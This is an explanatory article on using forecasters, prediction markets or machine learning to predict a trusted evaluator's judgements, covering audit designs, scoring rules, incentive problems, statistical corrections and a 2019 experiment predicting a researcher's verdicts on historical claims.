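# Amplifying trusted forecasters with other forecasters, prediction markets or machine learning

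## What does it mean to amplify a trusted forecaster?

Amplifying a trusted forecaster means having other people, a market or a computer model predict what a careful and respected judge would conclude, and relying on those predictions for questions the judge has no time to consider. The judge still works through a small sample of the questions to check how good the predictions are. The method uses tools from forecasting tournaments and betting markets, but the forecasts are about the judge's considered opinion instead of an election or a price. Its proponents have suggested it for reviewing research, making grants, moderating online discussions and overseeing AI systems.

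Ozzie Gooen proposed a simple example in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (2018). A reviewer called Samantha scores research papers from 1 to 10. Her procedure is long and thorough, and many people trust her scores, but she can't review every paper. So other people predict her scores. In the basic version, they have a month to make predictions on 100 papers. At the end of the month, ten of the papers are drawn at random and Samantha reviews them. After several rounds, outsiders can see how close the predictions come to her scores, how best to combine them, and how far to rely on the predictions for papers she hasn't reviewed.

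A *question* is anything that somebody wants judged, here the merit of one paper on Samantha's scale. Samantha is the *trusted evaluator*, a role that a panel or a fixed procedure could also fill, and her *judgement* is the answer she gives after the full effort that everyone agreed on in advance. A *predictor* is anyone or anything that forecasts the judgement. An *audit* is Samantha's review of a paper after predictors have committed to their forecasts, and the *audit probability* is the chance that a given paper gets one, here one in ten. Predictors do not know which papers will be drawn, so they have a reason to take care over all of them. *Resolution* is the settling of a forecasting question, by an event or a judgement.

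Gooen calls the questions "measurables", the evaluator's part the "judging evaluation subprocess", and the whole a "prediction-augmented evaluation process". He chose the word "process" because an individual who promises to judge things years from now may well fail to do it, and predictors need to believe that the audits will happen. He would therefore rather rely on an organisation, or at least on an individual with an organisation as backup.

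### Scaling and amplification

Gooen distinguishes two benefits. *Scaling* applies the evaluator's standard to more questions than she could judge herself, and does so sooner, because the predictions arrive before any review. *Amplification*, in his narrow sense, makes the evaluator's own work faster or better, for instance by letting her read the predictors' summaries of evidence and arguments.

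Scaling also lets the evaluator spend longer on each judgement. Gooen imagines a reviewer who normally spends 4 hours on each paper but could spend 40 on each one selected for judgement if predictors covered the rest. With 100 papers and a one-in-ten chance of selection, the reviewer would spend about 400 hours either way, not counting the predictors' time, but the predictors would now be forecasting the result of a 40-hour review. Readers gain more if the predictors can anticipate what the extra 36 hours would reveal. If they can only predict what a quick reading would have shown, about ten papers get a much better review and the other ninety are evaluated about as well as before.

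Amplification carries a risk that scaling lacks. Predictors want Samantha to arrive at the score they predicted, and they can use the summaries they write for her to push her toward it. Gooen recognized that such material could bias her and wanted it handled carefully. He expected scaling to matter much more than amplification, especially in early systems.

Later usage has blurred the distinction between the two words. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a 2019 post, describes an experiment in which forecasters predicted a researcher's verdicts on historical claims, and uses "amplification" for the whole method. The name comes from iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems by repeatedly combining human judgement with help from earlier models. From here on, "amplify" covers both of Gooen's senses unless otherwise stated.

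### Origins

The oldest version is a betting scheme that Robin Hanson proposed in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990). People would bet on open scientific questions, and an appointed judging organisation would give a verdict if the traders had not settled among themselves. Because careful judging would often cost more than a small market could pay, Hanson added an "audit lottery" that gambles the traders' stakes. If the gamble succeeds, there is enough money for a thorough verdict. If it fails, the bets become worthless and nobody needs to judge them. Hanson's *How To Fund Prestige Science* (2018) has traders bet on how historians would rank a scientific paper some 30 years later if it were randomly selected for them to evaluate.

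Christiano came to a similar design from AI safety. He told the Future of Life Institute that a person can show a machine what they want by examining one small decision at length, but nobody has time to do this for every decision. His project, which the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* lists with a recommended grant of $50,000, was to study systems guided by what a human operator would have done if consulted. The system always acts on a prediction of what the person would say. It also consults the person with a tiny probability, one in 100,000 in his illustration, so that it has some real answers to predict. Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, applied the idea to online comments. A trusted moderator judges a limited number, and a model learns from these judgements and other users' reactions to predict the moderator's decisions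 on the rest. Ought, a research organisation that Andreas Stuhlmüller founded, studied how people's judgements change with the time they have to think, and whether machines could learn to predict the judgements people make when they have longer. Gooen credited both with very similar ideas, but at the time he was mainly interested in human predictors.

### Predicting the world and predicting a judgement

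Predictors in forecasting tournaments usually forecast outcomes in the world, such as who will win an election or how many cars a company will sell. In an amplification system, they predict what Samantha will say, and the best answer can be different. Suppose a predictor thinks a paper's main finding has a 40% chance of being true, but a 75% chance of being accepted by Samantha, who is easily impressed by large samples. If the reward is for predicting Samantha, the predictor should answer 75%. Predicting her more accurately doesn't correct her systematic biases.

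The difference is one of degree, though. Even a question about a country's GDP is in practice a question about the figure a named source will publish. Gooen therefore counts ordinary forecasting platforms as a simple case of his scheme, in which the evaluator only has to look up a number.

It matters more that the evaluator stands outside the group of predictors. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design, called consensus-based auditing, in which a platform rewards users for agreeing with the final outcome that their own ratings produce. Its example is Community Notes, which users of the social network X use to label misleading posts. Under that design, a lone user who is right loses credit unless the others come to agree. With an outside evaluator, a predictor who notices that everyone else has misread the evaluator gains by disagreeing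 with them.

Bringing in a judge is worthwhile when events won't easily settle a question. Sometimes an answer takes too long to produce, as with a review that takes a working week per paper. Often the question is too vague. One claim in the 2019 experiment was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe had. A historian can give a reasoned answer to that, but no one could write down in advance the exact observation that would make it true. Forecasting platforms have tended to avoid such questions and use precise substitutes instead. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* gives the example of asking for the top score on an AI benchmark at some date when the asker really wants to know how close AI will then be to general intelligence.

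If a vague question has a good precise substitute, predictors can forecast that instead, and no judge is needed. Film quality is harder to replace, because precise measures such as revenue and awards miss much of what a viewer wants to know. A prediction of what a trusted reviewer will write is useful even to people who could not define quality. However, predictors then have to put some of their effort into anticipating the reviewer's habits, such as a tendency to give high marks.

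Other questions resolve too late. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* describes a group predicting what a trusted judge will say in ten years about how much a policy added to GDP between 2020 and 2030, compared with what would have happened without it. Waiting alone would not answer this, because nobody can observe the economy without the policy. When the wait is too long to be useful, an evaluator can give a considered estimate now, and the predictors can forecast that estimate. This allows quick scoring, though the estimate may be wrong.

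In all these cases, the method works best when there are many similar questions. If there is only one big question, predictors have no record to learn from, and readers can't tell whether the predictors are any good.

Predictors can also be machines. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) comes close to Samantha's situation. It compares GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI language model, with experts paid by The Unjournal, an open evaluation platform. Both rate working papers in economics and social science on the same seven criteria. The comparison measures how closely the model's ratings agree with the experts' ratings, which Klotzbücher and colleagues treat as a good but noisy reference.

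### Probabilities, scores and prices

Predictors in these systems usually state probabilities. For one paper, a predictor might give a 10% chance to a score of 5 or lower, 20% to a 6, 40% to a 7, 20% to an 8 and 10% to a 9 or 10. Adding the last two gives a 30% chance for the yes-or-no question of whether Samantha will give the paper 8 or more.

A single probabilistic prediction is hard to call right or wrong, so assessing a predictor requires many of them. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a predictor gives each of 50 papers an 80% chance of a high score, about 40 should get one. If only 30 do, the predictor is overconfident. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If Samantha gives 30% of all papers a score of 8 or more, someone who says 30% for every paper is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing what to read.

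The *Brier score* takes account of the ability to tell papers apart as well. It is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 80% gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and an unvarying 50% always gets 0.25. The person who says 30% about every paper averages 0.21. Now take a predictor who sorts the papers into two equal piles, says 50% for one pile and 10% for the other, and has both rates right. This predictor is equally well calibrated and averages 0.17. (Some researchers add the squared distances for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles all these figures.)

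The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and closer to zero is better. With logarithms to base 2, a forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores about −0.5, and a forecast of 5% scores about −4.3. The Brier and log scores differ most over confident mistakes. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 1.00, but their log scores are −6.6 and −13.3. A forecast of 0% in that case scores minus infinity. For forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as a wage, the log score uses the height of the predicted curve at the true value. That height depends on the units, so these scores are only loosely comparable with scores for yes-or-no forecasts.

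Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the real belief is q and the report is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. A person who believes 70% therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. If the penalty were the distance without squaring, the same person would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Paying predictors by unsquared distance would therefore encourage them to exaggerate.

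An *aggregate* is a single forecast made from many, most simply by averaging. Suppose three predictors give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, while their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The difference of 0.027 equals the variance of the three forecasts. The same identity holds for any group, so the averaged forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. It can score worse than the best member, as it does here, and averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting-tournament team, improved on the plain average by giving more weight to people with good records, among other adjustments.

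A prediction market aggregates forecasts through trade. In Hanson's illustration, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other pays $10 if it does not. Exactly one will pay, so the bank takes no risk, and buyers can resell whichever coupon they do not want. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, the market's forecast is a 32% chance of rain. Someone who believes the chance is 40% values the coupon at $4, so they buy it, which pushes the price up. The price only approximates a probability, because it also reflects how much risk people will bear, and a small purchase can move it a long way when few people trade.

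Coupons on a judgement work in the same way. Hanson lets judges divide their verdict. If they find 98% in favour of a claim, a $10 coupon on it pays $9.80, so the price becomes a forecast of how convinced the judges will be. For Samantha's papers, the organiser could refund every trade on a paper that isn't drawn for review, which makes the price an estimate of the score she would give the paper if she reviewed it. Gooen accepted that a market could work in principle, but he doubted that anyone could run one for as many questions as he had in mind, and he preferred platforms where people just state their probabilities.

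## How can a few expert judgements cover many questions?

Ten reviews can cover 100 papers if predictors commit to their forecasts before anyone knows which ten Samantha will review. At the start, the organiser publishes the papers, the scale, how much effort Samantha will put into each review, and the formula for paying predictors. The organiser draws the ten papers only after the forecasting deadline. Once Samantha has reviewed them, each predictor receives a score and a payment based on those ten alone.

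If the list leaked before the deadline, the predictors' accuracy on the audited papers would not show how accurate they were on the other ninety. To prevent disputes, the organiser can announce beforehand that the draw will depend on, for instance, next Saturday's national lottery numbers. Samantha should also review the papers without looking at the forecasts, unless the predictors' help is worth the risk of bias.

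Software for university courses already works much like this. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes a system in which students grade one another's assignments and teaching assistants check some of the grading. The instructor chooses how many assignments are checked, and by default the software picks them at random. A teaching assistant grades each of these using the same rubric as the students, then marks the students' reviews out of ten.

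### Paying for honesty and for effort

Take the yes-or-no question of whether Samantha will give a paper 8 or more, and let a predictor's score be 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. The organiser pays b dollars per unit of score on an audited paper and nothing on the others. With audit probability p, a predictor who reports r expects to receive

p × b × S(r),

where S(r) is the expected score for that report. The factor p × b does not depend on r, so it stretches or shrinks the curve without moving its peak. Under a proper scoring rule the peak is at the predictor's real belief. Honest reporting is therefore the best policy at any audit probability above zero.

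The expected reward for effort shrinks as audits become rarer. Suppose Samantha audits each paper with probability p and pays a predictor b times their score on each audited paper. If extra work on a paper costs the predictor $20 and raises their expected score from 0.75 to 0.80, it pays for itself when p × b × 0.05 is at least $20. That requires b to be at least $400 if Samantha audits every paper, and at least $4,000 if she audits one in ten.

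Auditing one paper in ten doesn't change the expected payment, because the organiser pays ten times as much one-tenth as often, but it makes payouts vary more. A forecast that scores 0.80 earns a certain $320 if Samantha audits everything. If she audits one paper in ten, it has a 10% chance of earning $3,200 and otherwise earns nothing, so the average is still $320 but the standard deviation is $960. People who forecast all 100 papers face less risk, because exactly ten of those papers will be audited. Someone who forecasts a single paper has a 90% chance of earning nothing, however good the forecast is.

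Rare audits save Samantha's time but not the predictors'. The organiser still has to cover $20 of each predictor's work on every paper, or $2,000 for the batch.

In this example, someone who does no work and answers 50% to everything still scores 0.75 and collects an average of $300 per paper. Subtracting 0.75 from every score leaves the incentives intact and cuts the expected payment for a diligent predictor to $20. However, predictors can then lose money, up to $3,000 on one audited paper.

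If an organiser with a small budget subtracts the baseline and forgives losses, predictors lose the incentive to be honest. Suppose a predictor gives a paper a 60% chance of a high score. Reporting 60% earns $360 if the score is high and nothing otherwise, an average of $216 per audit. Reporting 100% earns $1,000 or nothing, an average of $600. A base fee large enough to absorb the losses would restore the incentive, but it would cost the organiser more.

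For the papers that Samantha doesn't audit, predictors could be paid a constant amount or rewarded for agreeing with each other, as in "peer-prediction" schemes. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that, compared with a large set of these schemes, the constant payment gives stronger guarantees of honest effort and needs fewer audits.

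They explain that graders can see some features at a glance, such as an essay's length. If all students grade by length, they agree perfectly without reading the essays, and the audits have to outweigh the reward for that agreement. With a constant reward, a student's best choice doesn't depend on what other students do. They also reported that a system of this kind had worked well for three years in a large class. Their proofs assume that the trusted evaluators are noisy but unbiased, and that graders care only about their average reward.

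### Risk, luck and distrust

Most people care about risk as well as their average payment. Someone with no savings might value money by its square root, so that $400 is worth only twice as much to them as $100. If they believe a high score has a 70% chance, their best report is about 65%, because a forecast closer to 50% makes their payments in the two cases more equal. Rare audits can contribute to this distortion only indirectly, by requiring higher stakes. People who would ignore the risk in a $400 bet may worry about it in a $4,000 one.

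The organiser can restore honesty by paying people in chances to win a fixed prize, so that a score of 0.80 on an audited paper gives an 80% chance of winning. A person who will get either the prize or nothing wants the best chance of winning, however much they dislike risk. This doesn't solve the problem of effort, because a cautious person may still refuse to do $20 worth of work for a slightly better chance of a large prize.

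With few audits, luck can also hide the difference between careful and lazy predictors. A well-calibrated predictor who is 72% sure of the answer for every paper would average the example's score of 0.80. After ten audits, this predictor has a 71% chance of being ahead of someone who always answers 50%, and after 100 audits the chance is about 99%. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) studies the same problem in peer grading. It measures sensitivity, which compares the effect of effort on a person's score with the random spread of that score. Sensitivity rose as evaluators checked a larger share of the work, and total payments were lower when sensitivity was higher.

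Distrust has the same effect as a lower audit probability. If predictors think there is only a 50% chance that the promised audits and payments will happen, the organiser has to offer $8,000 per unit of score instead of $4,000. The problem is worse in Hanson's prestige markets, where the evaluation comes decades after the first trades. Predictors who have such doubts still do best by reporting honestly, but only if their doubts are unrelated to the verdict. If they suspect that the organiser will drop reviews that embarrass famous authors, they will do best by forecasting the reviews they expect to be published.

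Wei Dai's *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* (2016) started a debate about how rare audits could become. One commenter thought any workable system would need far more judging by trusted people. Christiano replied that he had not found a lower bound on the number of verdicts required, though he expected other limits. If a moderator charged a lot for each verdict, the system could use very few.

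Under the payment formula, this becomes impractical for people when audits are very rare. At a probability of one in 100,000, which Christiano once used to illustrate his AI proposal, b would have to be $40 million. A machine learning system doesn't have to be paid, but it needs enough verdicts to learn from. At the same probability, a million decisions would produce about ten verdicts, and a billion would produce about 10,000.

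### Correcting the predictions with the audits

Samantha's reviews can also correct an average over all the papers, including the ninety she never reads. Write fᵢ for the prediction on paper i and yᵢ for her score. With N papers and n random audits, the corrected estimate of her average score is

(1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all papers and the second over the audited ones. In words, this is the mean prediction plus the mean audited error. If the predictions average 6.4 and Samantha's ten scores are on average 0.5 below the predictions for those papers, the estimate is 5.9.

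The estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are. If predictors are too generous, they are on average equally generous on a random sample, so the second term removes the excess. The quality of the predictions affects only the precision. Suppose Samantha's scores have a standard deviation of 2. The mean of ten reviews on its own then has a standard error of 2/√10, or 0.63. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1/√10, or 0.32. Samantha would need 40 reviews to match this without predictions. (These figures ignore the finite-population correction. As she reviews a tenth of all the papers, both standard errors are really about 5% smaller.)

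Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this approach for machine learning in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They showed how to compute valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the system that makes the predictions, and demonstrated the method on data from several fields, including astronomy and ecology. The formula is older. Mani, Xu and colleagues point out in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator.

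Bad predictions can make the corrected estimate less precise than the audits alone. If the predictions vary as much as Samantha's scores, the correlation between them has to exceed 0.5 before the formula helps. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the predictions a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1:

mean audited score + λ × (mean of all predictions − mean prediction on the audited papers).

Setting λ to 1 gives the previous formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. *PPI++* chooses λ from the data and claims that the resulting intervals always improve on those from the audits alone.

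Mani and colleagues showed that this guarantee holds only for large samples, because the estimate of λ is unreliable with few audits. For normally distributed data, the weighted version helps only if the correlation between predictions and judgements exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.35 for ten audits and 0.10 for a hundred. Using the same audits to choose λ and to estimate the mean also tends to make the intervals too narrow. Splitting the audits into halves avoids this but raises the threshold for ten audits to 0.58. Samantha's predictors would easily exceed these thresholds, since the standard deviations in the example imply a correlation of about 0.87 if the predictions are well calibrated.

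The gain in practice can be much smaller than in Samantha's example, where ten reviews give as precise an estimate as 40 would alone. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) estimated the accuracy of five image-recognition models from a small number of human labels, using each model's confidence in its own answers as the prediction. With this method, 100 human labels gave about as precise an estimate as 150 would have alone.

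The predictor must also be independent of the data used for the correction. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) sets this condition when applying the formula to surveys that language models answer in place of people. Samantha's scheme meets this condition because the forecasts are final before she writes any of the reviews. If an organiser trained a model on her ten reviews and then used the same ten to measure its errors, the errors would look too small.

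Adding the mean error to every forecast removes the bias they all share, so the correction works for a funder who wants to know the average quality of a programme's papers. It helps much less with choosing a single paper to read, because the score Samantha would give any one paper still typically differs from the forecast by about a point. Some of that gap may be noise in her own scoring. Ten audits also give only a rough estimate of the size of a typical error. If the errors in those audits have a standard deviation of 1, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8, assuming errors are normally distributed.

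### Random or selective audits

If every paper has the same chance of an audit, Samantha will audit many papers that hardly anyone cares about. The organiser can instead give important papers a higher chance. If 20 of the 100 papers matter most, the organiser could give each of these a 30% chance and each of the others a 5% chance. Samantha would still audit ten papers on average.

The organiser can give some papers a higher chance of being audited than others, as long as the chances are fixed in advance and adjusted for. In the correction, each audited error is divided by that paper's audit probability, so an error on a minor paper counts 20 times and an error on an important one about three times. Payments need the same adjustment, to $1,333 per unit of score on the important papers and $8,000 on the rest. Samantha then reads six important papers on average instead of two, but the overall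 average is less precise, with a standard error of about 0.40 instead of 0.30 if errors are equally large on all papers.

Auditing by suspicion, where Samantha challenges the forecasts that seem wrong, is riskier. She finds more mistakes per review, but the audited papers no longer represent the rest. If she picks the ten forecasts that look most inflated and finds them two points too high, she can't justify subtracting two points from all 100. Predictors will also concentrate on the papers that they expect her to challenge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists versions of the method that can handle non-random selection. These work only if the selection depends entirely on recorded information, so they can't correct for a hunch that Samantha never wrote down.

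Predictors may also have an incentive to misreport if their own reports affect the chance of an audit. Suppose an organiser audits 30% of forecasts of 80% or more but only 5% of lower ones, and pays the same rate for each audited forecast. A predictor who believes 70% expects 0.05 × 0.79 = 0.04 units of paid score from an honest report and 0.30 × 0.78 = 0.23 from reporting 80%. Dividing the payment by the audit probability removes this incentive. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) makes use of the dependence by basing the chance of a check on the grades that students report. This takes less work from teaching assistants than a fixed chance, but one student's report can affect another's reward.

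Selective audits are attractive for online moderation because most comments are easy to judge and there are far too many to read. In 2016, Christiano proposed virtual moderation, an early version of the audit idea in which a learning model predicts the moderator's verdicts. If a user's votes are a poor guide to those verdicts, the model can learn to discount them. Christiano also imagined that each reader might eventually get a personal view of the discussion.

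A reader of the proposal soon described an attack in which someone creates several accounts and finds or writes comments that the moderator is sure to hide. The accounts vote on these comments in a fixed pattern, so the model learns to associate the pattern with hiding. The attacker then applies the pattern to somebody else's comment to get it hidden. Christiano answered that fake votes alone could do little damage on average, since a good learning algorithm will predict nearly as well as one that ignores them. He agreed that an attacker who can also post unlimited comments is more dangerous, and suggested charging each author for the cost of evaluating a comment. Random audits don't remove this weakness, because someone who writes half of the comments also writes about half of the audited ones.

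Wei Dai suggested combining the model with a betting scheme by Vitalik Buterin, in which people bet on what moderators would decide. The model would set the opening odds, and anyone who thought it was wrong could bet against it. Moderators would review the comments with the most disagreement, either between the model and the bettors or among the bettors. Christiano hoped that the people on each side of a dispute would put up enough money to pay for the review. Another commenter objected that this assumes enough people notice the disputed comment.

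Audits triggered by disagreement also miss any mistake that all the predictors share. Choosing some audits at random is a simple precaution. If five of Samantha's ten reviews are random and five go to disputed papers, the random five still allow an unbiased correction, although its standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.45.

### Why prizes for the top few distort forecasts

Forecasting tournaments often give prizes to the best few scorers instead of paying everyone by score. This fixes the budget in advance, but forecasters can then improve their chances of winning by misreporting what they believe. Suppose 20 people all report an honest 70% on a single question and the best score wins. A newcomer who also reports 70% has one chance in 21 of winning the tie. By reporting 71%, the newcomer wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The others have the same reason to exaggerate.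 Once they have all moved to 100%, a person who reports 99% wins alone whenever the event doesn't happen.

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated the effect in a tournament with five questions and 30 other players. Their test player knew the exact probability distribution behind each answer. Reporting these distributions honestly gave the player a 13.46% chance of finishing in the top three, compared with about 10% for a player picked at random. Distorting one forecast raised the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The advantage of distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared after roughly ten questions.

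Rare audits make this problem worse, because only audited questions affect the ranking. A contest with 50 papers and five audits has as few scored questions as the simulated tournament, no matter how many forecasts the players submit.

Competition for rank also discourages people from sharing what they know, which is a loss for an evaluator who hopes to learn from the predictors' arguments. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster said that they commented less because sharing had become a disadvantage, especially in tournaments with money at stake. The low rates could also reflect the time it takes to write comments.

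They also found a fault in the scoring on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform. Its rule averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, so a question that settled early still counted in full. For example, a question might have a 10% chance of settling as "yes" within two weeks, and otherwise close as "no" after a year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the answer is "yes", but only about 4% of it if the answer is "no". A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore does best by reporting 74% at the start. An audit system with the same rule would have the same problem if Samantha finished her reviews of good papers sooner than her reviews of bad ones. The remedy is to weight each forecast by the share of the originally planned period that it covers.

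For prizes, Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. If the number of tickets rises too slowly with the score, people have little reason to work, and if it rises too steeply, the incentive to gamble returns. They also suggest rewarding a whole group for its joint accuracy, so that members gain by sharing information. Another of their formulas pays each forecaster partly for their own accuracy and partly for the accuracy of the aggregate. It works only if the score directly sets the payment, so the organiser cannot know the total cost in advance.

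### Dividing the budget between predictors and evaluator

An organiser with money left over can spend it on more audits or better predictions. Doubling Samantha's reviews from ten to 20 would cut the standard error of the corrected average from 0.32 to 0.22. Reducing the standard deviation of the prediction errors from 1 to 0.71 would have the same effect, and would also give better estimates for the individual papers that Samantha never reviews.

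The organiser must also decide how much research to pay for in each audit. In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, Gooen argued that the evaluator may need to do little more than read what the predictors found. Suppose the predictors share all their evidence and their aggregate is well calibrated. More research may then change the evaluator's verdict, but the expected change is zero. If the predictors put the chance that a policy worked at 60%, a deeper study might move the evaluator to 90% or to 10%. Calibration implies chances of 62.5% and 37.5% for these two results, so they still average to 60%. The predictors' best estimate stays the same, but their rewards become more variable. Gooen concluded that the evaluator's main task could be to check calibration, and that most of the research money should go to the predictors, who ought to be cheaper.

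The argument depends heavily on its assumptions, as Gooen partly acknowledged. Calibration can't be taken for granted, and an evaluator's research may be valuable for reasons other than scoring predictors. Incentives are also a problem. If Samantha only reads what the predictors have written, a predictor who finds a serious error in a paper's data gains nothing from it unless they or someone else publishes it. If she is likely to check the data herself, predictors have a reason to look for the error first and forecast a low score.

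If the evaluator always agreed with the predictors' average, the scheme would also become the consensus-based auditing that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe, where a lone predictor who is right loses credit. The low-effort approach is therefore safest when Samantha sometimes investigates much further than the predictors did, and they can't tell in advance when she will.

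## Can forecasters predict what a trusted researcher will conclude?

In 2019, a group of 19 forecasters predicted a researcher's verdicts on historical claims far better than her own quick guesses did. The experiment produced only eight verdicts, and two smaller rounds with the same researcher had gone badly, but it is probably still the most direct test of the method with human predictors.

The researcher was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who writes a blog series called "epistemic spot checks". She investigates claims from the early chapters of a book to decide whether to trust it. Because the checks take a lot of time, she joined two forecasting projects, Foretold and Parallel Forecast, to see whether other people could predict her findings. Gooen helped create Foretold, the online platform that collected the predictions. Van Nostrand wrote in *Epistemic Spot Check* (2019) that if people became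 good at predicting her findings, prediction markets could partly replace her investigations.

### Two unsuccessful pilots

The pilots used two books about the fall of Rome. Forecasters predicted Van Nostrand's answers, and she then judged some of the claims. She usually answered with a range, because she was estimating how likely she would think a claim was after ten hours of research, though in the second pilot she spent 10 to 45 minutes on each one. For example, she gave 64% to 93% to the claim that the cheap, mass-produced goods of Roman Britain had disappeared by 600 AD.

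Vague questions were hard to answer. One asked whether disease had been a "very high" burden in Roman cities. Van Nostrand expected to settle it in two minutes but ended with a range of 60% to 90%, partly because she couldn't say where "high" stopped and "very high" began. She also misread one of the book's claims, so her question attributed Rome's population growth to falling death rates instead of high fertility. She noticed the error only after she had answered, as she admitted in *Epistemic spot check* (2019), her write-up of the first pilot. Forecasters who predicted that answer well were therefore predicting her verdict on a claim the book had not made.

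After the second pilot, Van Nostrand published the group's predictions for five claims that she never checked, but the ranges were too wide to be very useful. For the claim that new coins almost stopped reaching Britain in the early fifth century, the range was 31.6% to 94%. She wrote in *Epistemic spot checks* (2019) that the predictions so far "haven't been very accurate". The organisers agreed, and pointed out that forecasters had put about a tenth as much total effort into the pilots as into the main round.

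### The main round

The third book was *The Unbound Prometheus*, David Landes's history of industrialisation in Europe. Van Nostrand picked ten claims from it and added a question about the reliability of the whole book. She rated the importance of each claim from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on a first estimate of each. Most of the questions asked how likely a claim was to be true, but one asked for the average French wage before the industrial revolution as a percentage of the British wage.

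The market opened in mid-October 2019 and closed on 27 October, with prizes of up to $65 per question. The organisers recruited the 19 forecasters from other forecasting platforms and from events linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Some were about as skilled as superforecasters, who have ranked among the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments. Others had much less experience. The forecasters predicted the distribution that Van Nostrand would give after about 45 minutes of research, and explained their reasoning in comments. They could see the running average of everyone's predictions, and each received a base fee and a bonus for beating that average. The organisers later doubled the payments because their formula was too harsh.

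Van Nostrand then used a random number generator to draw eight of the ten claims, and had six hours to judge them all. Before she started, the organisers gave her the sources and models from the forecasters' comments, with every probability and general opinion removed. On the claim that Britain's legal climate had favoured industrialisation, for instance, they cut a forecaster's remark that it was probably true but kept the point that the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had limited royal power and strengthened merchants. Once she had settled on her answers, she read the full comments and predictions. She was allowed to revise her answers at that point but changed none of them.

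To test her consistency, the organisers had her draw two of the eight claims at random and research each for three more hours. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and entered her answers again. The organisers concluded that she was highly consistent and reliable, but these checks were fairly weak. She wrote in *Epistemic Spot Check* that the two claims she drew "least benefited from additional time", because they were narrow factual questions with a limited amount to read. She had stopped work on several others after an hour while she was still very uncertain, and more research would probably have changed those answers more. Rereading her notes showed that she gave similar answers when she used the same evidence, but not whether she would find the same evidence if she researched the claims again. Since she didn't spend the full ten hours on any claim, nobody knows how well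 she had predicted what she would conclude after that long.

### How accurate the predictions were

The organisers averaged the recruited forecasters' final predictions and scored the result with a version of the log score. The average prediction scored about −0.5 per claim, and Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates scored about −4. These are roughly the base-2 log scores of a 70% and a 5% forecast for an event that happens. The gap of 3.5 means that the group typically put about 11 times as much probability where her eventual answer fell as she had after three minutes.

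After this round, the organisers decided to add a comparison group from Positly, a website that supplies paid workers for surveys and similar tasks. These crowdworkers earned about $15 an hour, and the best three got a $35 bonus. Their average prediction also scored about −4. The recruited group did better on every claim, although both groups found the same claims hard. If the groups had been equally good and the claims independent, there would have been a less than 1% chance of one group beating the other on all eight. However, the claims were not really independent, because they all came from one book and the same people predicted them. The scores also varied so much between claims that the two groups' 95% intervals overlapped for most of the forecasting period.

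It is hard to tell why the crowdworkers did worse. Nobody had told them that Van Nostrand chose the claims and would judge them, so they couldn't use her earlier posts to learn her habits. They put in less effort and used only simple distributions, which can score very badly when the answer falls outside the expected range. Their bonus also went to the top three, which rewards exaggeration. The recruited forecasters may have been more skilled, but they may also have won because they knew the evaluator or worked harder.

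Most of the recruited group's gain came from the first two predictions on each claim. The organisers thought this might be because the person who went first on most claims was one of the best forecasters. Another possible reason is that later forecasters stayed close to the running average. Many found it natural to copy the average and edit it slightly, and the organisers added a shortcut for doing so. The 19 forecasters' predictions were therefore not independent.

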